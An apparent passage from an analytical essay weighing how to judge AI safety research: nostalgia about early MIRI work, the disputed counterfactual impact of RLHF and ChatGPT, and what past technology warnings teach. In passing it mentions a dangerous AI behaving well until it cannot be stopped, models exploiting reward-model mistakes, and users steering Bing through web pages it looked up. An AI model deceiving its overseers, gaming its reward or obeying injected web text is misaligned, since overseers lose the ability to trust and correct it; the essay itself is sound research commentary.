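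Ngo's point about graceful failure is partly right. MIRI (2020) quoted Nate Soares as saying that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and the organisation stopped focusing on it. Few research groups announce a failure so plainly. But the plan was safe only if the team could tell that it hadn't solved the problem. If it wrongly believed it had succeeded, it might have switched the AI on. Years before, Dai had asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his mistakes if he were the only philosopher.

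MIRI's failed research was a newer, engineering-heavy programme, separate from agent foundations. MIRI continued its theoretical work alongside it and published two new mathematical frameworks in 2020, so the failure isn't evidence that the early theory came to nothing. Outsiders also can't check how good the newer programme was, because most of it stayed secret.

### Less flattering and more hopeful retrospectives

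The people who ran the older programme at MIRI are critical of it, though if the field were generally nostalgic, we might expect them to be the most nostalgic. MIRI wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". In December, MIRI (2024) said the work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and it now concentrates on persuading governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its leaders also criticise current research, most of which they think avoids the central difficulties.

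*Have we already lost?* (2026), written in April, looks back only two years. Its author sets out the plan that AI safety researchers were following in mid-2024:

1. Gain time, mainly through voluntary commitments by AI companies to pause if their models became too dangerous.
2. Build AIs that could double or triple the productivity of research, and keep them under control with methods that only had to work at that level.
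3. Use the AIs' labour to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped they could improvise it. The author says the community put great effort into carrying out the plan, but that many of the policy efforts failed, AI advanced faster than hoped, and some of the more ambitious technical research didn't pay off. However, improvised alignment of current models went "a fair bit better than expected". The author answers no to the title question.

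This is harsher on the recent past than we would expect from nostalgia, and it counts both good and bad surprises. But the author wrote the plan from memory in 2026, when hindsight could have affected which assumptions seemed important. A commenter also objected that it was the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and not of the whole field. Ngo's account of the early community has the same problem, since it is easy to treat a few well-known people as representative of everyone else.

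Other assessments from 2026 suggest that current work is going well. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But the article itself argues that some of the biggest problems remain.

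*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) is more cautious and guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done. Its author's fears have eased over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. Alignment researchers can take credit only for the progress. If language models happen to be easier to align than the systems people imagined in 2010, current researchers will look more successful than earlier ones even if they are no better at their jobs.

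MIRI and the optimists also judge progress by different standards, so both could be describing the same research accurately. MIRI asks how much of the problem of aligning superhuman AI remains, while someone who compares today's models with what they feared in 2015 will see a great deal of progress.

### How to compare two periods fairly

A fair comparison starts with typical work from each period. A researcher could list everything the main organisations and forums published on alignment from 2010 to 2014 and from 2022 to 2026, then draw 30 items at random from each period. The samples might differ a lot from Ngo's examples. Another LessWrong writer chose as a representative piece from before 2020 a post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about how an AI could learn people's preferences from the state of the world. That topic is much closer to ordinary machine learning than to Löb's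 theorem. This is a single hand-picked post, so it can't replace a random sample.

Graders should then apply the same criteria to both samples, preferably without knowing the dates or authors. They could record whether each item aims to introduce a new concept, contains a result that others can check, and applies to existing systems. They should mark aims and results separately, because Ngo mostly praises early researchers for what they were trying to do, while his critics ask what they achieved.

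The purpose of the work also affects how people judge it. In 2013, Yudkowsky told Open Philanthropy that he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an unrelated AI project decades later. He expected that developers would have to design an AI for safety from the start. Companies didn't build today's language models that way, so it isn't surprising if the early mathematics fits them badly. Ngo now hopes to apply agent foundations to neural networks anyway, so its usefulness today depends partly on a purpose it didn't originally have.

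A comparison between older and newer programmes can reverse once it accounts for effort and for how long ideas take to be recognised. Suppose an older programme took 100 person-years and produced 3 ideas that people now consider valuable, while a newer one took 1,000 and produced 12. The newer one has four times as many valuable ideas, but the older one has 2.5 times as many per person-year. If people have so far recognised only a third of the newer programme's valuable ideas, its true total is 36, slightly more per person-year than the older one. Comparing work at the same age can reduce the effect of this delay, for instance by asking what a paper from 2012 had led to by 2015 and what one from 2023 has led to by 2026.

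The early programme was small. MIRI spent $1.73 million in 2016 and about $1.9 million in 2017. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy's grants in 2017 included $30 million for OpenAI, almost $10 million for university groups and $3.75 million for MIRI. But lack of money doesn't fully explain MIRI's results. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) mentions a projected budget of about $6.8 million for that year, more than three times what it spent in 2017, and reports only "limited progress" in its newer research.

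Comparisons also have to separate an idea's merit from its adoption. Open Philanthropy said it gave MIRI little partly because agent foundations had not won much support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that those researchers didn't yet take the risks seriously. If funders rely on popularity, an unpopular programme may stay unpopular because nobody funds it, though many ideas are unpopular because they are bad. Adoption can also be hard to see. One commenter traced current research on deceptive AI to the older theoretical tradition, although few of the people doing that research would say they work on agent foundations.

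The table shows which of these steps three of the retrospectives took.

| | Typical work from each period | Same criteria | Effort and time | Merit apart from adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ngo's first post | No, mostly highlights of the early period | Partly, but often judges aims instead of results | Compares funding, but not results per dollar | Yes |
| MIRI, January 2024 | No, gives an overall verdict | Yes, judges its own work and others' by what is still needed | No | Yes |
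| *Have we already lost?* | No, covers one recent plan | Yes, compares each part with expectations | No | Yes, separates carrying out the plan from its success |

None of them drew a sample, the step that would best reveal nostalgia bias. In Morewedge's experiments, people mistook the great television shows of the past for typical ones. To show that Ngo makes the same mistake about research, someone would have to find out how good typical early work was and compare it with his impression. Without that, nostalgia is a plausible but unproven explanation for his view. He might be right that a larger share of early researchers aimed at deep theories. The case for field-wide nostalgia is weaker still, because MIRI's leaders and several of Ngo's readers think little of what the early work achieved.

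## Estimating what would have happened without a technique

RLHF is probably the most widely adopted technique to come out of AI safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all adopted it for their chatbots, so a record of techniques would mark it as "in use". But companies like it largely because it makes models more useful, and some people who are very worried about AI think the world would be safer if safety researchers had never worked on it.

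Whether they are right depends on how much later someone else would have developed RLHF, if at all, and with what side effects. Nobody can observe this, so both sides have to argue from indirect evidence.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used human judgments from about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

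1. The contractors write examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

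The scores have a precise meaning. If answers A and B score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. In the third step, OpenAI also penalises the model for drifting too far from the one produced in the first step, because a model optimised too hard for the score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

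A company can also stop after the first step. Much of the dispute is about whether that would have been nearly as good.

Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. The first experiments used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Christiano also tried it on a language model that year, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano then led a follow-up on summarising text and left OpenAI at the start of 2021. OpenAI released InstructGPT in early 2022 and ChatGPT that November. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

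InstructGPT behaved better than GPT-3 in some ways. When a task required it to stick to a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased. These improvements are only weak evidence that RLHF will keep a much more capable AI safe, because RLHF trains a model to produce what looks good to people, which can include outputs that aren't good.

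### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended this research less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He had never expected RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge an AI's actions and a dangerous AI might behave well until it is too late to stop it. He hoped to solve such problems with more ambitious methods, such as debate. But these methods also learn from human feedback, which is slow and expensive to collect, and before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought learning from it was impractical. RLHF was meant to show that it was practical and to give researchers real failures to study.

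He also argued that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because imitation worked nearly as well for commercial purposes and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He thought ChatGPT became popular so quickly because it was easy to use and because most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as an extra $10 billion of investment.

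Christiano thought this was far too high, because if every important event got that much credit, the effects would add up to much more than the actual variation in investment. He later corrected the arithmetic, because the squares of independent effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each shift it by $10 billion. It turned out that Habryka was counting everything that companies such as Google and Microsoft spent on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5% in that total.

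They still disagreed about how much time was lost because of this. The table shows their estimates and one from a reader of Ngo's second retrospective.

| What is missing from the alternative history | Whose estimate | How much later powerful AI would arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
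| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| Everything safety researchers did to advance AI | A reader of Ngo's post | 2–4 years at most |

Only the two estimates for ChatGPT contradict each other. The rest of the spread, from days to years, comes from removing different things.

### Three disputed comparisons

In the second post of *What just happened?*, Ngo sided with Habryka. He cited OpenAI's finding that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Ngo added that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result would be powerful evidence that imitation is a poor substitute for RLHF. But Ouyang and colleagues report the result for GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, so it measures the combined effect of all three steps in InstructGPT's training.

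A better comparison in the same paper, which Christiano co-wrote, uses models that all have 175 billion parameters. Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to a model trained only with the first step, imitation, 73% of the time. On the reward model's scale, these are leads of about 1.7 points and 1.0 point. If preferences fit a single scale, imitation supplied about 0.7 points of the improvement and the two later steps about 1.0. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works nearly as well.

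Ngo passed on a warning from METR founder Beth Barnes that InstructGPT had probably overfitted to its raters' tastes, and he later accepted that this might shrink the hundredfold advantage a lot. However, Ouyang and colleagues also recruited raters who had supplied no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did. A bigger problem is that raters aren't customers, so a product can succeed without being the one raters prefer.

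The second comparison is between two models that OpenAI offered before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests suggesting a real but modest difference. One user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in a few small Turing tests, and on the day ChatGPT came out thought it was far better at conversation. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because the models may also have had different training data. Some people also call text-davinci-002's training RLHF, because the model learned to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. By their definition, both models used RLHF, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without it.

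Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious in early 2023 for its unhinged replies. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and thought it showed what companies would have had without RLHF. He was relying on Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. By 2026, Ngo was stating as fact that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF.

Even if Bing was trained without RLHF, as guessed, it may have been a bad example of imitation training. One commenter pointed out that Bing repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF, did not. Some users were also trying to steer Bing through the web pages it looked up. So Bing is evidence that a chatbot without RLHF can go badly wrong, but only weak evidence that a carefully trained one would have. Habryka offered a sensible test, and was willing to bet that if Microsoft tried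 to fix Bing with more imitation training and no RLHF, its errors would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

### When "someone else" is a colleague

Christiano was confident that others would have developed RLHF, and gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial bottleneck.

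Ngo makes the same point about all three leading companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for larger language models, arguing in part that safety research needed them. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said he had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy". Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to work on alignment. If Ngo is right, the people who would have done this work anyway were mostly other safety researchers, who also told themselves that someone else would do it.

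The estimate therefore depends heavily on who is missing from the alternative history. RLHF might have arrived a few months later without Christiano, because Irving and Schulman were nearby, but it might have taken years without anyone who worried about AI. A researcher choosing a project needs the first estimate, while a community deciding what to encourage needs the second.

Ngo complains that researchers kept finding safety reasons for work they wanted to do anyway. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Part of his evidence was that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size. He withdrew this criticism after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

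Habryka remembered arguing with some people working on RLHF who thought it might well not happen without them. They considered it harmless because they doubted it would do much to help companies sell AI. Christiano says he always expected RLHF to come eventually, when companies needed it, and that having it earlier gave safety researchers a head start on the next problem. But everyone else got it earlier too. If benefits and harms both grow in proportion to the length of the head start, a longer one makes the net effect larger but doesn't change whether it is good or bad.

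### Would progress have come back faster?

Christiano also used the overhang argument. An overhang is unused potential, such as cheap computer chips that nobody yet knows how to use well, that builds up while something holds progress back. When the obstacle goes away, progress jumps. Christiano thought that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realized what it could do. He expected this and similar effects to cancel most of the benefit of waiting.

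Ngo finds this too convenient. People who speed up one input to AI, such as algorithms or investment, assume that some other input will limit progress later, but other safety researchers have found reasons to speed up those inputs too. Hardware was the best candidate for a lasting limit, but Ngo points out that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and natural gas production. He also notes that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility of runaway improvement in software alone, which more hardware spending today would not slow.

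One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Its defenders accept that speeding up AI makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. They hope that progress will be slower once AI is nearly dangerous, even if software drives it, because fewer chips will be available by then. That would give researchers and governments more time with the systems they most need to study.

Suppose, for example, that without RLHF dangerous AI would arrive in 100 months, and researchers would have nearly dangerous systems to study for the last 18. With RLHF it arrives in 88 months, but they have such systems for the last 24. They lose 18 ordinary months and gain 6 especially useful ones, so they benefit overall only if a useful month is worth more than three ordinary ones. If RLHF also attracts so much money for chips that the final period stays at 18 months, they lose 12 ordinary months without gaining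 any useful ones.

ChatGPT attracted a lot of money, which counts against the argument in this case. The reader who defended the argument agreed that impressive demonstrations could undermine it by drawing more investment into hardware. Another reader, who had once found the argument extremely convincing, thought recent events were reasonable evidence against it. The argument could still be right about other kinds of research, such as a method that makes nearly dangerous systems easier to study without making them easier to sell.

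### Was there a better route?

A simpler explanation of what happened, from a commenter on Ngo's series, is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when models were weak, and that anyone who drew attention to powerful AI was bound to inspire some people to build it. If so, safety researchers may have advanced capabilities more than alignment without making a mistake, because no feasible approach would have produced a much better ratio of the two.

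This may be true, but it is a claim about alternatives that nobody tried, so it needs as much support as Ngo's. One alternative was to stay out of AI companies. A reader of Ngo's second post thought that if everyone concerned about safety had refused to work on capabilities, alignment would now be further along relative to what AI can do. Another reader objected that this compares the field with an ideal version of itself. He thought alignment was further along than it would be in a world with no safety researchers. They could both be right, since they are comparing the field with different alternatives.

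Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, told Ngo that he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He was willing to rethink his career if those choices had made things worse, but thought Ngo was taking it for granted that they had done almost no good. Marks listed several ways today's AIs are better than they could have been. They mostly refrain from causing havoc, though they could cause a lot of it, they reason in text that people can read, and they are of some use on tasks where nobody can easily check the answer. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. Neither estimated how much RLHF had contributed.

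### Comparing rival histories

A more careful estimate would separate the questions that these arguments run together.

1. Decide who or what is missing, then write two or three rival histories of what would have happened instead.
2. For each history, estimate how many months the technique was brought forward, as a range.
3. List the benefits and harms separately, so that an empty column stands out.
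4. Ask critics to do the same before they see the first set of numbers.

The next table does this for RLHF. All the ranges are invented. Benefits and harms are in weeks of useful safety research gained or lost.

| What would have happened instead | Months brought forward | Benefits | Harms | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colleagues soon develop RLHF | 3–6 | 2–5 | 1–3 | −1 to +4 |
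| Chatbots stay unpopular until someone develops RLHF | 12–24 | 6–12 | 8–20 | −14 to +4 |
| Chatbots become popular anyway, with cruder training | 12–24 | 8–20 | 1–4 | +4 to +19 |

The lowest estimate of the net effect is the lowest benefit minus the highest harm, and the highest estimate is the highest benefit minus the lowest harm. RLHF was brought forward by the same number of months in the last two histories, but it did much more harm if chatbots needed it to become popular. Christiano and Habryka were therefore right to argue about whether chatbots needed it.

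A defender might give the three histories chances of 40%, 40% and 20%. Taking the middle of each range, the defender would find that RLHF gained 0.9 weeks on average. A critic who accepts every range but gives chances of 30%, 60% and 10% would find an average loss of 1.4 weeks. Both results are much smaller than the ranges, so neither person should be confident even about whether RLHF gained or lost time. But they can see that they disagree mainly about how popular chatbots would have become without RLHF, which is easier to investigate than whether RLHF was good for the world.

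Ngo would probably distrust this exercise. He wants people to treat appeals to very hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalisations by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. A reader replied that he saw no great alternative to people doing their best with such questions. That seems right, since the claim that safety researchers sped up AI also depends on a counterfactual. But another of Ngo's suggestions fits the procedure well. He wants people to say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and to admit it when those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

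### What people knew in 2017

Even if RLHF did more harm than good, starting work on it in 2017 may have been a good decision. Language models were weak, the experiments involved games and simulated robots, and many in the field doubted that learning from human feedback was practical. Researchers could have foreseen that a method for getting AI to do what people want would also help companies sell AI, but a product with 100 million users five years later was much harder to foresee.

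Later decisions should be judged separately because the people making them knew more. OpenAI already had a commercial service when it was preparing InstructGPT, and it trained the model on prompts from that service's users. Habryka says he had been warning people since about 2021 that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. He says he may be misremembering the details, but some of these exchanges took place online, so someone could check them.

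Contemporaries' opinions are also useful. Yudkowsky, who was seldom impressed by this kind of research, praised the paper on summarising text because the team had noticed that the method breaks down when pushed too far and had measured how much. When a reader brought this up, Ngo moved slightly towards the view that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

Christiano thinks the best argument against his work concerns its timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on ideas they could test on smaller models. It would be unfair to expect Christiano to have known this in 2017. But he had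 hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018, and it took until 2019, which was an early sign that the later steps might take much longer too.

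## Drawing lessons from fears about earlier technologies

People also judge warnings about AI by what became of warnings about other technologies. Some argue that earlier fears were mostly foolish, so fears about AI probably are too. Others point to scientists who foresaw a danger years ahead, and hope that AI researchers can do the same. Both sides usually choose their examples after learning how the earlier warnings turned out.

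### Coffee, trains and the printing press

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He cited the Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper clippings about such panics. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, made a similar point that June at the Munk Debate in Toronto. He mentioned Socrates' worry that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and an old belief that train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 km/h. According to algon33's *The Doomers Were Right*, LeCun has also compared fears about AI to fears about coffee.

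A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum set out the argument in 2023 as follows:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

Writing, printing and trains serve as examples because they turned out to be safe enough to keep. Someone who warned against using airships for mass transport was right, so airships never appear on such a list. The examples therefore support only a weaker first premise, that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. We could apply that premise to AI only if we already knew that AI will turn out to be safe.

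The writer Alan Jacobs made the same objection in the margins of Andreessen's essay. He asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive.

The objection defeats the argument, but neither Andreessen nor LeCun relied on that argument as heavily as his critics suggest. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. He dismisses the risk of extinction mainly because he thinks AI is code, which isn't alive and has no goals. Before the debate, LeCun told The Hub (2023) that turbojets became safe only because people spent enormous resources on them, and that engineers had given up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets because they were too dangerous. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*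 thought that Melanie Mitchell, who argued on LeCun's side, had relied more on past false alarms than LeCun had.

LeCun still uses the comparison. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he likened limiting access to AI on security grounds to limiting the printing press in the 15th century. His examples of abandoned technologies are also selective, because in every case people stopped in time. Astral Codex Ten gives tobacco and leaded gasoline as cases where they didn't.

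### What a fair sample would contain

The argument depends on how often warnings about new technologies prove right, so a fair sample would consist of warnings, including those about technologies that governments banned, developers abandoned, or engineers made safe at great cost. Dangers that nobody warned about belong on a separate list because they show how often people miss a danger, not how often a warning is false.

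Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted that anyone had shown whether needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. The sociologist Allan Mazur began to address this question for health warnings. He assessed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book, including those over asbestos, thalidomide, the pesticide DDT and the flavouring MSG. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

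If someone drew five of these cases at random, the chance of getting five false alarms would be less than 1%. A speaker who lists five false alarms and no true ones almost certainly didn't choose them at random, unless warnings in other fields are much less reliable than these were.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from government officials or campaigners, and they tended to appear when no other health scare was in the news. The amount of media hype was unrelated to whether a warning was valid. But he already knew the outcomes of the cases when he found these patterns, and with only 31 cases, some of the patterns could be due to chance.

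Lawless's list covers only warnings that became public controversies. A scientist's warning that led a company to quietly drop a product would not be on it.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other people had called needless regulation and confirmed only four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the restrictions on saccharin, on food irradiation and in response to a maize disease. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and another third are undecided.

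Finding 4 false alarms in 88 cases does not show that only 4 in 88 fears are mistaken. If all the undecided cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to more than 30. Hansen and Tickner also left out alarms that never led to regulation, which makes sense in a study of regulation but excludes mistaken fears such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of the study because it labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Mazur's book was one of the main sources for the 88 cases, so the two studies overlap.

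Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) considers only predictions from the 1920s onwards that technology would destroy civilisation, a narrower comparison that might seem more relevant to AI. All of them have failed so far, but nobody could have written the essay if one had come true. Some were also partly right. In the early 1930s, British politicians who warned that bombers would wipe out European civilisation foresaw the bombing of cities but greatly overestimated its effects. Landau-Taylor himself concludes that people should judge each new prediction on its technical merits.

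### Looking for successful foresight

The opposite argument often begins with Leo Szilard, a physicist who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and saw that it could be used in bombs. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) recounts how, in 1936, he persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. After the discovery of fission, he and several colleagues convinced many physicists and journal editors to withhold results so that Germany couldn't use them.

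Alexander admits that people on his own side misuse this story. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander found this a useful warning against being sure that superintelligence is impossible, until he noticed that it has the same flaw as the argument about coffee, since one expert's mistake is very little evidence of how often experts are wrong.

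Szilard's record is also mixed. In 1950 he popularised the fear of "cobalt bombs" that could make the whole Earth radioactive. Nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor argues that fallout spreads too unevenly for such a bomb to work. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt suggesting that America pursue atomic weapons, so he helped bring about the technology he feared.

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the scenario workshops, looked for more cases like Szilard's. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) scored each of 20 leads from 0 to 10 on seven criteria.

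| Criterion | What earns a high score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes | 10 |
| Complexity | The solution required a complicated prediction | 5 |
| Novelty | The threat was unlike earlier ones | 3 |
| Severity | It mattered to the whole world | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Most scientists weren't worried | 2 |
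| Specificity | The solution was useful for little else | 2 |

None of the 20 was a clear example of foresight, and none scored higher than Szilard's 7.24. AI Impacts called six promising but described only five: Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, preparations for solar storms, and efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus. The sixth may be the Fukushima nuclear plant, which it rated similarly for further research.

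These scores are rough. One researcher spent about half an hour on each case, and more than half of the cases could have beaten Szilard's score within their margins of error. Fleming's warning scored highest, at 7.11, partly because AI Impacts thought he gave it more than 20 years before the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria. But researchers had already reported resistant staphylococci when he gave it in 1945, so he was less far ahead than AI Impacts thought.

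The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, scored only 5.70. People often cite it as a model for AI, but the experiments were already under way, so the danger could have been immediate. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book predicting mass starvation in the 1970s, scored slightly higher at 5.99. The scores measure how early people acted and how little help they had, not whether they were right or their actions did any good.

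Ehrlich's inclusion shows that failures could make the list. AI Impacts wanted them there because it hoped to learn whether humanity rarely solves problems in advance because the attempts fail or because nobody tries. But it found its leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward. These methods turn up famous failures and well-documented disasters. They are unlikely to turn up an engineer who spent the 1950s preparing for a danger that never came, if nobody wrote about the work. Even for a 2006 conference on quantum-resistant encryption, 45 minutes of searching didn't turn up enough information to score it.

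This gap affects one of the survey's main findings, that nearly all the cases offered more feedback than people expect AI safety work to have. AI Impacts suggests that either such feedback is common or AI is unusual in lacking it. Efforts without feedback may also fail more often and leave fewer traces for a survey to find. A better approach would be to list every warning in the science Nobel lectures from 1940 to 1970, including those nobody remembers, and then find out what happened.

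### When a warning is heeded

Successful warnings can be as hard to recognise as forgotten ones. In the prevention paradox, people act on a warning, the disaster doesn't happen, and the warning then looks needless.

How much a quiet outcome should count against the warning depends on how good the response was. Suppose that the danger was real with probability h, and that the response had a chance e of averting it if it was. If a real danger would certainly have caused a disaster without the response, then the probability that it was real, given that nothing happened, is

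he / (he + 1 − h)

The table starts from even odds that the danger was real (h = 0.5).

| Chance that the response would avert a real danger | Chance that the danger was real, after a quiet outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |

When a predicted harm doesn't occur, that is strong evidence against the warning if people did little to prevent the harm, but almost no evidence if they responded thoroughly. To learn more, researchers need to look for damage that occurred before anyone acted, or in places where nobody did.

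The year 2000 computer problem is a disputed case. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy did much less and also had few serious failures. But programmers found real errors during testing, and countries that prepared less could still benefit from repairs that software suppliers made for everyone. AI Impacts judged the problem easy to fix, even for those who started late. The repairs were probably necessary for many important systems, but the full amount spent is harder to defend.

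The case for acting on the ozone layer is stronger. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage it. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments signed a treaty to cut production of the chemicals. The warning was right even if companies would have switched to substitutes without the treaty, though the treaty might then have mattered less.

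Landau-Taylor nevertheless counts pollution among the failed prophecies, because industry solved it. He also says the solutions took research and money, and that most wealthy countries made them compulsory. Acid rain, one of his examples of a solved problem, was also among the 88 supposed false alarms. An American government programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known harm, which supports the sceptics. But it also found damage in sensitive mountain forests, and warned that more forests might suffer if the pollution didn't fall.

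People can also use the prevention paradox to excuse any failed warning. In 1976 the American government began vaccinating people against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived, and the campaign caused some deaths. Most Americans didn't get the vaccine, so vaccination can't explain why the virus didn't spread.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 raises the same problem. In February 2019 the company announced the model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce convincing fake news or misuse it in other ways. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), OpenAI let a few news outlets try a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

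In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of gradually larger versions, and in November it released the full model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that alternatives to GPT-2 were available by November and that the feared harms never occurred. People can draw different lessons from these facts.

| What happened | Why the fear looks overblown | Why the caution looks prudent |
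| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody observed the feared harms | The model was too weak to do much damage | Avoiding harm was the purpose of the delay |
| Alternatives appeared before the full release | Withholding one model couldn't prevent misuse | OpenAI could see how people used them before deciding |
| OpenAI released everything after nine months | There had been no good reason to wait | It changed its policy as evidence came in |

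The alternatives are the most informative of these facts, because they show roughly what happened without OpenAI's precautions. If people could use similar models freely and still did little harm, the delay probably wasn't the reason. In the formula, that would mean e was low, so the lack of visible harm would be evidence against the fear. This evidence is limited because people who spread propaganda don't say which model they used.

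But concluding that the decision was bad would be outcome bias. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use such a model, and a nine-month delay did little harm, whereas a release could not be undone. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release wasn't particularly useful for GPT-2 because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

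Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, looked back on the episode in a 2024 essay that Willison (2024) discussed. He thought OpenAI had been right about the risks but wrong about when they would arrive. He still wanted governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects, but had become more cautious about giving them power, because they rarely give it back.

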